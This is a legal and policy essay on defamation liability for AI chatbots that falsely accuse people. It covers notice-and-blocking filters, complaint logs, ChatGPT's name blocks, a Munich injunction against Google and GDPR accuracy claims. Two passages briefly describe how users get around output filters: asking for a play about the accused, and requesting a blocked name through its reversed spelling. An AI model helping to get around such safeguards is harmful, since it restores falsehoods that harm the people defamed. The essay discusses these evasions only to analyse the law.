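Little data exists on how much true information developers already withhold. The smaller Apertus model's refusals rose steeply during its assistant training, which is a warning, although the prompts were not specifically about misconduct. A developer that reports fewer false accusations should also report how many well-documented accusations its model now leaves out. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the model has become more accurate or just makes fewer accusations of any kind.

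Small developers can also object that liability favors large companies. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh expects that even weak claims will be expensive to defend, and that AI companies may be unable to get insurance. The richest companies could pay their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to. Precautions can also favor large companies when most of their cost is fixed. If a test set and a namesake system cost $500,000 a year, that is half a cent per user for a company with 100 million users and 50 cents per user for a company with one million.

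Volokh also gives the usual answer that the law generally lets injured people sue innovative industries, partly because the threat of liability encourages safer designs. A false accusation from a small company's chatbot can cost someone a job just as easily as one from Google's. But a small company reaches fewer people, so a precaution prevents less harm, and negligence law already allows for that by comparing a precaution's burden with the harm it prevents. A start-up might reasonably have its product decline questions about private people's criminal records instead of building a custom system to distinguish people who share a name.

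### What leaving out a precaution suggests

The table sorts the precautions by cost and evidence. The last column is an inference from the cases, since no court has ruled on any single precaution.

| Precaution | Category | What leaving it out would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that quotations and cited articles exist | Cheap and proven for text the system can search | Negligence, if an invented source supported the accusation |
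| Grounding answers about people | Cheap where search is available; proven for general errors | Negligence, if the model guesses about little-known people from memory |
| Checking accusations against cited pages | Cheap, but uncertain because developers have not published catch rates | Negligence in a product that displays citations |
| Training for abstention | Costly in true answers; proven for general facts | Little by itself; negligence if tests had shown frequent guessing about people |
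| Telling namesakes apart | Uncertain | Negligence in a large search product, since Battle's suit made the danger known |
| Stricter rules for accusations | Costly in true answers; uncertain | Negligence only if a narrow rule would have worked |
| Repeated samples and internal signals | Experimental | Almost nothing |

A developer that considered a precaution and rejected it for good reasons is in a better position than one that never thought about the problem. Volokh notes that OpenAI's 100-page 2023 report on GPT-4 discussed hateful content and advice on self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. He cites a 2007 California decision, *Gonzalez v. Autoliv*, which treated a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury as evidence in a design defect case.

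None of these omissions would normally be enough for a public figure to prove reckless disregard, because *St. Amant* requires serious doubts, not just a missing check. Switching off a check that works could be stronger evidence. Suppose a deployer runs a source check for a month, and staff confirm that 900 of the 1,000 accusations it flagged were false. A manager then turns it off because it delays each answer by half a second. If the product later calls a senator a fraudster, he could have an expert run the old check on that sentence. If the check flags it, the senator can argue that the manager knowingly released a class of accusations that were 90% false, and that the accusation against him belonged to that class.

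## Responding to a report of a false output

A senator who relies on a 90% error rate has to persuade a court that doubts about a class of accusations count as doubts about the one against him. His case is simpler if he wrote to the company beforehand, quoting the accusation and enclosing proof that it is false. Anyone who read and believed the letter knew that this particular statement was false, so a company that was only careless before the letter can be acting knowingly after it.

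### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Volokh developed this idea from the case of R.R., a man whom a chatbot falsely linked to a federal crime, using invented quotations attributed to real publications. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines R.R. telling the company that the quotations appear nowhere and that no record of a prosecution exists. An employee could confirm this by searching the web and a news database. Volokh argues that if the company then lets the program keep making the accusation, it acts with actual malice.

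The company could leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Engineers would write the filter once, then add an entry to its table of barred assertions whenever a notice proved correct. In the abstract of the published article, *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023), Volokh calls the argument tentative and compares the system loosely to the takedown procedure for copyright infringement.

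He relies partly on his comparison with bookstores and partly on cases about property owners. In one of these cases, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written a defamatory message about a woman on a tavern's restroom wall. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, but the bartender was busy and left it there. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owner responsible for republishing the message, although nobody at the tavern had written it.

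Volokh thinks reasonable steps to block a known falsehood should be both necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for knowing defamation. He doesn't argue enough for the claim that they are sufficient. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 repetitions of the accusation against R.R. The company knows that the other two are false, so on a literal reading of *Sullivan* it has actual malice however good the filter is.

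Actual malice is best read as requiring a knowing publication. If an editor strikes a false sentence but the printer uses the old version by mistake, the editor knew the sentence was false but did not knowingly publish it. The same reasoning should protect a company that reasonably believed its filter worked, until its own tests or a further complaint showed otherwise, though no court has decided the point.

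Jotwell's review of Volokh's article agrees that a jury could probably find actual malice if a company received compelling evidence of falsity, could fix the problem and did nothing. It cautions that damages may be hard to prove, because someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames him may never discover who else has read the falsehood.

### New wording, false complaints and honest disputes

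A tavern that learns of a defamatory message on its wall can wipe it off once, but a language model writes a new answer each time. A filter that looks for a person's name near the word "convicted" will therefore miss "served time for fraud" and may block "was never convicted". Volokh accepts that any filter will make both kinds of error, but the law would require only reasonable steps. He would also make the company prove that a better filter is impractical, instead of having courts assume it. In 2023 he thought that a firm whose model scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could probably detect an accusation of embezzlement against one named person.

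That reply is stronger now, because a second model can compare the meaning of a draft sentence with the blocked claim instead of matching words. Some users will still evade the filter, for instance by asking for a play about R.R.'s trial. Volokh expects that few users will do this and that those who do will distrust the output.

False complaints are a more serious problem. A politician who really was convicted of a crime can also complain that a chatbot's statement about the conviction is false, and a company that loses nothing by removing the statement may not check closely. Under copyright law, a user whose post is removed can object and have it restored, but a chatbot's statement has no outside author to object, and users seldom learn that something is missing. PPC Land has reported that German businesses systematically use a European notice procedure to remove critical reviews.

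Volokh would not make a company investigate a genuine dispute, as when a program accurately reports an allegation from a credible source, such as a newspaper, and the subject denies it. This exception protects much of what voters need to know. It should not protect a program that states the allegation as fact, but the company should correct that error by restoring the attribution to the newspaper rather than deleting the story.

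A complaint doesn't prove that a statement is false. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would therefore require a notice to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false in enough detail for the company to verify it. The company would be liable only if the statement caused actual harm and the company unreasonably failed to act. It would not be liable if the user had asked for the accusation or supplied it.

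A company can reasonably ask for an explanation, but if it insisted on the exact prompt, it would exclude many of the people with the best claims. A tenant may know only that a landlord turned him down because "the AI said you set a fire". The company can ask him for the prompt and also search for the accusation itself.

If a large company received 50,000 complaints a year and spent 40 minutes checking each, it would need about 20 full-time reviewers. Volokh compares this work to that of a newspaper reporter who calls R.R. and hears from him that he never pleaded guilty to anything. She has to look into his answer before publishing, even though such checks take a newsroom a great deal of time. The comparison seems fair for companies with hundreds of millions of users, and a small deployer would receive fewer complaints.

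### From the complaint to the retest

Suppose a pharmacist, Ingrid Paulsen, writes to a developer that its chatbot told a customer a state board had revoked Paulsen's license for selling opioids. She encloses a certificate from the board. The developer's log might read as follows (the figures are invented).

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | Letter arrives at the legal department, which sends it to the product's duty engineer |
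| 1 | Reviewer records the claim: "A state board revoked Paulsen's license for selling opioids" |
| 2 | Board's public register shows an active license and no discipline; reviewer marks the claim false |
| 2 | Engineer temporarily blocks all answers about Paulsen |
| 3 | Test on an internal copy without the block: 14 false answers in 200 trials |
| 5 | Claim-level filter goes live and replaces the block |
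| 6 | Retest: no false answers in 300 trials |
| 7 | Reviewer writes to Paulsen with the result |
| 61 | New model, same filter: 2 false answers in 300 trials, both using "surrendered her license" |
| 62 | Engineer extends the filter; retest finds none in 300 trials |

The reviewer writes down the claim itself because the output's wording will change. If there are several claims, she must separate them. For example, Paulsen's letter might deny that she lost her license but not mention a fine, which may be real.

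Reproducing the falsehood takes many trials. At the measured rate of 7%, a clerk who asks the chatbot once has a 93% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten attempts, the chance of having seen nothing wrong is still 48%, and it takes 42 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the accusation. "We could not reproduce the problem" therefore means little without the number of attempts. The prompts should also vary, from "Who is Ingrid Paulsen?" to "Why did she lose her license?"

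The retest produced 300 answers, none of them false. If the filter had left the rate at 7%, the chance of that result would be less than one in a billion, so the filter clearly works on these prompts. By the 3/n rule, though, the 95% upper bound on the remaining rate is about 1%. If 2,000 people a year ask about Paulsen, as many as 20 could still get a false answer.

The mix of questions matters too, because a developer could get a reassuring result by retesting with easier questions. Perhaps 12 of the 14 false answers came from 60 questions about her professional record. If only 100 of the 300 retest questions were of that kind, the upper bound on the false-answer rate for those questions is about 3%.

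For a claim of actual malice, the log is good evidence that the people responsible believed from day 6 that they had stopped the accusation, so a repetition on day 20 would look like a mistake. But the log also proves that the company knew on day 2 that the accusation was false. If the company had left the chatbot running unchanged until day 40, the log would be Paulsen's best evidence. The temporary block therefore matters, even though the engineers intend to replace it.

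The log is weaker evidence against a negligence claim, and it is no defense to one based on what the chatbot told people before day 0. Paulsen could argue that ordinary testing would have found the problem earlier. A careful reviewer would also ask the chatbot the same questions about 50 other pharmacists, since the cause may not be specific to Paulsen.

The company's reply should not promise that the falsehood will never return. It can truthfully give the test result, explain how to reopen the case and commit to checking again when the model changes. Keene alleges that Google's summaries repeated the claim that he had received a life sentence about a year after Google apologized.

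### A report that stops with the lawyers

The entry for day 0 may be the easiest to get wrong. In February 2014 General Motors began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken about a decade.

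His report, published that June, describes several warnings that never reached the right people in a usable form. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the position of the switch to the airbags' failure to open. GM had the trooper's report in its files that year, but the engineers investigating the airbags did not use it for years. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers were settling claims over crashes, and outside counsel warned them that a jury might award punitive damages. The lawyers pressed for an engineering investigation in 2011, but it made slow progress, and the general counsel learned of the problem only in early 2014.

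A complaint about a chatbot can get stuck in the same way. A lawyer who receives Paulsen's letter will think about whether Paulsen might sue, how much she could recover and what to write back, but none of this changes what the chatbot tells the next customer. The bring-home requirement might help a company whose lawyers kept the letter to themselves, although the judge in *Starbuck* was not convinced that a legal department is separate from the people responsible for the outputs. A company that never forwarded the letter has almost no defense against a private figure's negligence claim.

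GM's engineers treated stalling cars as a customer convenience problem rather than a safety problem, which made the fix seem less urgent. A developer makes a similar mistake if it files a report of an invented murder conviction under "answer quality", in the same queue as a wrong film release date. Reports of false accusations need their own category, with a deadline and a named person who can order the output blocked.

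### Crude and careful fixes

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding when it tried to write certain names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the answer whenever one of the names came up, whatever the context, and the user saw a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response".

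ChatGPT generated accusations of bribery against Hood, an Australian mayor and whistleblower, and of sexual misconduct against Turley, a professor. TechSpot reports that after Hood threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed to filter out the falsehoods and blocked ChatGPT from printing his name. The filter still worked when ChatGPT was asked to print a blocked name from its reversed spelling. OpenAI later removed the block on the name David Mayer.

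A name block is a very effective way to stop a falsehood about a person. It takes minutes to install and works however the model words the accusation. But the block on Brian Hood's name also kept ChatGPT from stating that he had exposed the bribery, and from discussing anyone else named Brian Hood. Someone who depends on being found, such as a lawyer or a plumber, might reasonably consider this a second harm.

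Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps and not the API through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Users of those products could presumably still have read the original accusation. A developer that confirms that an output is false should also send the correction to its deployers, or apply the filter to everything it serves.

A claim-level filter, like the one in Paulsen's log, removes only the accusation, so users can still ask about her pharmacy. The developer can also keep the filter when it replaces the model. However, the filter can miss new wording, as it did on day 61 of the log.

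If the falsehood comes from a document the system retrieved, the developer can correct or exclude that document. This works well when a single web page contains the error, but not when the system has merged two accurate pages about different people. A copy of an excluded page may also appear later on another site.

Model editing changes some of the model's internal numbers so that it gives a different answer to a particular question. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training text. Both are still unreliable, since an edit may fail when the question is worded differently and may disturb answers about related subjects. They also work better on real facts than on invented ones. If the model is guessing that Paulsen lost her license, it may have no stored claim for engineers to remove.

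Retraining has a similar limitation. A Dutch user asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models, in a dispute that the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) lists as settled. According to the record, OpenAI answered that its training data has no index of people, and that it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every mention of the user. It promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training. That might protect someone's privacy, but removing text about an obscure person could also make a model guess more about them.

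The times and ratings in this table are estimates, since developers have published little about how they handle complaints.

| Fix | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Minutes to hours | Loses all answers about the person and any namesakes | High, in products that use it |
| Claim-level filter | Hours to days | Loses some true statements and denials close to the claim | Good, but new wording can get through |
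| Corrected retrieval source | Hours to weeks | Small, unless the page had other useful content | Fair; another page can repeat the error |
| Model editing or unlearning | Days to weeks | Unpredictable changes to related answers | Uncertain; ends when a new model replaces the old one |
| Retraining | Months | Few for the complainant, but a very high cost | Uncertain; the new model may make the same guess |

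For most complaints, a developer can sensibly start by blocking the person's name for a day or two, then switch to a filter for the specific false claim and correct any source that caused the error. Retraining is too slow to resolve one person's complaint, though confirmed complaints can help the developer decide what the next model needs to learn.

### Readers who have already seen the falsehood

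None of these fixes corrects the statement for the customer who has already read that Paulsen lost her license. Many states have retraction statutes that limit damages if the plaintiff doesn't ask for a correction before suing or if the publisher corrects the statement in time. Georgia's statute counted against Walters, who had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Retraction statutes vary, and legislators wrote most of them with the press in mind. California's covers broadcasters and news publications that appear at least weekly, and a chatbot does not obviously fit. Under Texas's broader law, a plaintiff who doesn't request a correction within 90 days of learning about the statement can't recover punitive damages, and a correction generally has to go out within 30 days in a way likely to reach substantially the same audience.

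A newspaper corrects a false report by printing a notice where readers of the original will see it. A chatbot's audience is scattered across private conversations, but the developer may be able to find those conversations in its logs and send each user a correction, which a newspaper could not do for everyone who bought a copy. It is unclear whether a court would accept or require this, and searching users' conversations intrudes on their privacy. The intrusion seems justified when the output falsely accused someone of murder or child abuse.

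### An injunction without fault in Munich

An American plaintiff who sues for damages has to prove fault. When Google's AI Overviews linked two German publishers to subscription scams, the publishers wanted the statements to stop, and German law let them ask for that without showing that anyone at Google was careless.

Their lawyers sent Google a formal demand on February 2, 2026, by letter and email. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to an online form. They submitted the complaint again. A search on February 10 still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

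On May 28 the Munich court granted an interim injunction. It treated the Overview as Google's own statement because the system had evaluated the sources in its own words and added connections between companies that appeared in none of them. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. Under German law, damages would still normally require intent or negligence.

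Google argued that it should have to act only on an obvious violation, and that it could not tell from the complaint whether the publishers had ties to the dubious companies. The judges replied that Google could have compared the Overview with its cited pages without contacting anybody, and had not done so even after the complaint. They left open whether a duty to check begins only with a notice, since Google had received one. They also said that Google's position would leave a gap in the protection of reputation, because the publishers couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the accusation.

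The court required Google to prove that the seriously damaging claims were true, whereas American law usually requires the plaintiff to prove that a statement is false. Anonymous customer reviews weren't enough proof. The publishers failed to get an order against the statement that they worked with a certain debt collection firm, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden and their sworn statement had not addressed it. Someone writing a notice should therefore answer each false claim separately.

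By the time of the hearing, the Overview had changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that the danger of repetition had passed. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and the algorithms might still produce the old text. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) concludes that switching off one answer is not enough. On this reasoning, Paulsen's log would probably not satisfy the court, because 300 clean answers can't rule out a false one.

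That rule is demanding for a system whose answers vary, and it gives a developer a strong reason to block a name entirely rather than use a more precise filter. But the injunction prohibits only specified claims in the form shown in the judgment. SKW Schwarz also describes a ruling from four days later, in which a Berlin court refused to treat AI-written texts about cheap imitations of branded perfumes as Google's own use of the trademarks. Those texts largely followed the linked search results. The Berlin case was about trademark law, but it suggests that an answer carries less risk when it stays close to its sources.

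The Munich ruling was not final when issued. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal and regarded the errors as "specific and narrow". No appeal decision was known as of early December 2026.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

The publishers could not use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects people, not companies. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and requires whoever controls it to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A regulator can order a correction without proof of fault, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a fine requires intent or negligence.

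ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, as the murderer of two of his sons. Euronews (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children. These details made the story more convincing and would make it hard to argue that it was about somebody else. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

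According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a lawyer at noyb argued that a small disclaimer can't make up for spreading false information. The same report puts the maximum penalty under the GDPR at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI could have added a filter on Holmen's name in minutes, but the case page of noyb (2025) still listed his complaint as pending in late November 2026. The page shows that the Irish regulator had taken the lead by June 2025.

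The main enforcement action to consider accuracy has also failed so far. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision it published in December 2024, and Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the provisions it found OpenAI had violated. A court in Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land, the court's reasoning did not address the substance of the alleged violations, so the ruling gives no guidance on whether a hallucination breaches Article 5(1)(d).

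What counts as a correction is also unsettled. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output about Holmen and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results. OpenAI could answer that a filter is a reasonable step because no reader would see the accusation again, but the model would still be as likely to generate it. If the regulator treats that tendency as inaccurate personal data, OpenAI would have to change the model itself, using methods that can't yet guarantee the result.

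## Records that show care or its absence

The company will have to prove what it did, whether a regulator accepts a filter or demands a change to the model. A jury may hear the case three years after release, when the model is out of use and half the team has left, and will probably trust what the staff wrote at the time over what they remember. No law requires a company to keep a file on false statements about people, so the list of records below is inferred from the cases and ordinary engineering practice.

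### Seven records

A developer about to release an assistant that answers questions about people might start its file with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the product could harm someone and gives the cause, likely victim and planned precaution for each. For example, the assistant might retrieve a report about an arsonist and attribute his crime to a dentist of the same name. The analysis is evidence that the developer considered the risks before release. A plaintiff can attack it for omitting a hazard that was already public, such as the confusion in Battle's suit. He can also use it to prove that the developer foresaw the harm, but the warnings that chatbots display already prove that.

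The test plan lists the query classes, the number of questions in each and the grading method. The plan and the results together establish what the developer knew about its error rates, and when. An opposing expert will ask who was in the test group and how many accusations the grader missed. She will also compare the plan with the results, because the developer needs to explain any class that appears only in the plan.

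Release criteria are the limits that the results must meet. The developer might require the 95% upper bound on the rate of false accusations to be below 0.1% in every class of questions about private people. The document's date matters because it helps show whether the team set the limits before seeing the results. If the bound for one class is 0.14% and the team raises the limit to 0.2% the next morning, the document mainly proves that the team knew it had failed. The change is easier to defend if the team found a real mistake, such as a grader that counted denials as accusations, and recorded the correction. A plaintiff can also argue that the original limit was too lax.

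The person with authority to stop the release should sign the release decision, list the results she read, and attach any objections with her answers. Her signature helps a public figure suing the company, because he has to identify who knew what. But without it, the company may have no witness who can explain what she believed and why. If a test engineer objected that the assistant confuses people who share a name, the signer's answer should be as specific as "we added a check and the rate fell from 5% to 0.4%," not just "Noted."

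A record of rejected precautions lists, for each one, the number of accusations it would be expected to prevent, the true answers it would block, its cost, and a date for reconsidering it. Such a record is the developer's best reply to an expert who proposes a reasonable alternative design. The expert can still recalculate the figures, or show that a check that was too slow in March had become fast and cheap by November.

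The last two records, the complaint log and the checks after release, cover the period when people are using the product. Monthly samples of live answers and a retest after each model change show that the developer kept checking, and they protect it from the charge that it tested only an older version. But people who read a bad report then know about the problem, so leaving the product unchanged after that is a new decision to keep publishing.

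Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can use these records more easily than the company can. He may generally use a company's own statements against it, while a company that offers its own records usually has to show that it kept them as a routine part of its business. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court would not let a railroad rely on a statement it had taken from a train's engineer after an accident, because the main use of such statements was "in litigating, not in railroading." A release file that the company's engineers used in their work is therefore more useful in court than one that lawyers assembled later.

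### Linking the evidence to a claim

Engineers in aviation, rail and offshore oil use an assurance case to explain why people should believe a product is safe, because test reports alone don't include that explanation. An assurance case is a written argument that starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence.

A developer that claims "this product rarely invents accusations against private people" first has to make the claim precise. It might define "rarely" as in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, "private people" as those named in fewer than ten news reports, and an invented accusation as one that is false or unsupported about that person. It might limit the claim to the September version, in English, with search on. A short case, with hypothetical figures, could then look like this.

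| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions resemble real ones | Comparison with 20,000 user conversations | Users who share their data may ask different questions |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a false accusation | 2 found in answers about 12,000 different people; the grader caught 80% of planted accusations | Planted accusations may be easier to spot than real ones |
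| No important class is much worse | Separate test of each class | 4 false accusations in 3,000 answers about people who share a name with a criminal |
| The rate will stay low | Monthly samples and a retest after every change | A sudden increase could go unnoticed for weeks |

Two accusations in 12,000 answers give a 95% upper bound of about 6.3/12,000, or 0.053%. Dividing by 0.8, to allow for accusations the grader missed, raises it to 0.066%, or about 1 in 1,500, so the claim about the overall rate holds. The claim about classes fails because four accusations in 3,000 answers give an upper bound of about 0.31%, or 0.38% after the same correction. The developer could rewrite the main claim to exclude people who share a name with a criminal, but that would not protect the dentist. It would be better to have the assistant decline questions about these people's criminal records, and then test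 again.

Even a sound case for this claim would not prove reasonable care, because the developer also has to argue that it took every precaution worth its burden. To argue that, it needs the record of the precautions it rejected.

People who write assurance cases usually want to find that their claim is true. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A developer can guard against this by paying somebody outside the product team to argue that the claim is false, and keeping that argument on file.

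### What existing standards leave out

A developer could follow every major documentation standard and still not know how often its model falsely accuses people.

The generative AI profile in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to what a court would need. It lists hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", among 12 risks. Its suggested actions include comparing outputs with known facts, checking citations, giving test results to whoever can approve a release, documenting the trade-offs behind that decision, and counting take-down requests. Under the heading of privacy, it also warns that wrong inferences about individuals can harm them. But its measurement actions include no accuracy test for statements about named people, and each company sets its own tolerance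 for risk.

NIST expects organizations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. A company that identified false accusations as a risk but decided not to measure them would therefore have to record that decision, which its managers could find hard to explain to a jury.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI, and independent auditors can certify compliance. An organization has to assess risks, including the effects of its systems on individuals, and keep records. The standard's list of controls covers testing, monitoring and a way for outsiders to report harm. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or prescribe a test of statements about people. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has and follows a process, but weak evidence that its chatbot is accurate.

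The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too. Its transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is stricter but applies only to models with "systemic risk", not to the products built on them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists the four risks it specifies: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of human behavior. Early drafts also treated violations of fundamental rights as a core risk, but the third draft moved them to a category the firm calls "only if you find it". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers who sign the code still have to consider fundamental rights when they list potential risks.

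A signatory could argue that large-scale false accusations threaten people's privacy and dignity, but it would first have to conclude that the threat is systemic. If it did, it would produce much of the file by following the code. The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on systemic risks and precautions before putting the model on the market. It adds that the code suggests assigning clear responsibility for those risks, with oversight by senior managers where appropriate. The underlying rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones a year later, on the timetable described in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

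System cards contain more data on hallucination than any of these standards requires, but recent cards lack a separate rate for false statements about people. A card is also a public summary, so it is not the natural place to record an engineer's objection or a rejected precaution. A developer would have to document all of this itself.

### *Grimshaw v. Ford*

Thorough records can hurt the company that wrote them. In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries.

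The evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (California Court of Appeal, 1981) came largely from Ford itself. The company's crash tests had punctured the fuel tank at 21 miles per hour. Its tests of modified cars had shown that repairs worked. A Pinto with two added reinforcing members, which cost $2.40, did not leak when tested at 20 miles per hour. A package costing $15.30 would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Sign-offs and test results both went from engineers through their supervisors to the vice presidents. In April 1971, a product review meeting discussed a report recommending that Ford save $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a part costing $4 to $8 per car.

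The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award, finding evidence that Ford had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits."

The passages of the report that the court quotes give the savings but put no value on the injuries, so the report was hardly a cost-benefit analysis. The better-known Ford memo, which valued a death at $200,000, was a separate document about fuel leaks in rollovers, written for federal regulators. Ford also did not redesign the failed prototype and test it again, which the court described as standard practice among engineers. A developer would be in a similar position if a manager approved a release that had failed its own criteria, and her only recorded reason was the cost of delay.

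In *Grimshaw*, "malice" meant consciously disregarding the probability of injury, which is closer to criminal-law recklessness than to actual malice. Under *Gertz*, such disregard is usually not enough for punitive damages in a defamation case. But if a court treated a chatbot's answer about a dentist as a private matter, like the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet*, knowingly accepting the risk might be enough in some states. California has since required stronger proof for punitive damages, and its Supreme Court later disapproved *Grimshaw* in a ruling on evidence of industry custom, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy reports.

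A proper analysis might not have helped Ford. For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analyzed the risk. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Companies that put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, faced larger awards, apparently because the figure gave jurors a starting point. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002) describes later experiments in which the size of the award also depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

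These were hypothetical cases about cars, in which the company had weighed safety against money. Most of the burden of blocking accusations is the loss of true information. Jurors might forgive a company more readily for protecting true information than for protecting its profits, though nobody seems to have tested this. A developer should at least describe the loss in plain words, with examples of the true answers a filter would remove, and not just give a jury a figure of $5,000 per ruined reputation. Writing no analysis would be worse, because the developer would struggle to explain why it rejected a precaution.

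### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to what employees tell a company's lawyer, but added that it does not protect the underlying facts. A company therefore does not make its test results privileged by sending them to its lawyers first. If a manager emails counsel to ask whether a release is lawful, the email is probably privileged, but a plaintiff can still ask her under oath about the error rate it mentions.

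A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. It rarely covers work the company would have done anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A law firm had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons. Routine testing before a release looks even more like ordinary business.

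In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to let the press keep its editorial deliberations private on constitutional grounds, reasoning that a plaintiff who has to prove what an editor believed must be able to ask about it. An AI company presumably couldn't keep its release meetings private on those grounds either.

Claiming privilege can also hurt a company, because it generally can't present its favorable tests as proof of care while withholding the unfavorable ones as legal advice. It makes more sense for engineers to record facts and decisions in ordinary documents, and for lawyers to give their advice separately.

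### Does ignorance pay?

A developer may be tempted not to run tests if a jury could see the results. Under *St. Amant*, skipping them could help the developer's defense against a public figure's claim, but it fails as a defense when a private figure sues for negligence.

The invented figures below show how the two effects combine over a year. If the developer doesn't test, it loses half of its private-figure suits, at $200,000 each, and neither of its two public-figure suits. Testing costs $100,000. Acting on the results costs another $400,000 and removes three quarters of the private-figure suits, and the developer loses one in five of the rest. If it tests but doesn't act on the results, it loses three quarters of the private-figure suits and one public-figure suit, for $2 million.

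| Choice | 20 private figures would sue | 2 private figures would sue |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Test and act | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Test and do nothing | $5,100,000 | $2,400,000 |

Testing and acting on the results is by far the cheapest choice when 20 people would sue, but not testing is cheapest when only two would. The actual malice rule makes testing and doing nothing so expensive. Not testing costs little in the last column because so few private people sue. Many will never learn what a chatbot told their landlord, and others can't afford a lawyer. Liability alone therefore gives developers too little reason to test for the errors that victims are least likely to discover.

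A company also gets little protection from ignorance that it arranged. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that had copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. The fryer it bought to copy was made for a foreign market and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent and gave a favorable opinion. To be liable, Pentalpha had to have known that it was causing infringement, and it argued that it hadn't.

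Eight of the nine justices ruled against it. Justice Alito wrote that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact." He could see no reason for not informing the attorney except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability." Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

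A developer would be in nearly the same position as Pentalpha if it hired an outside auditor to assess its chatbot's accuracy about people, but removed the questions about county officials because it expected terrible results on them. The auditor's favorable report would then help the plaintiff.

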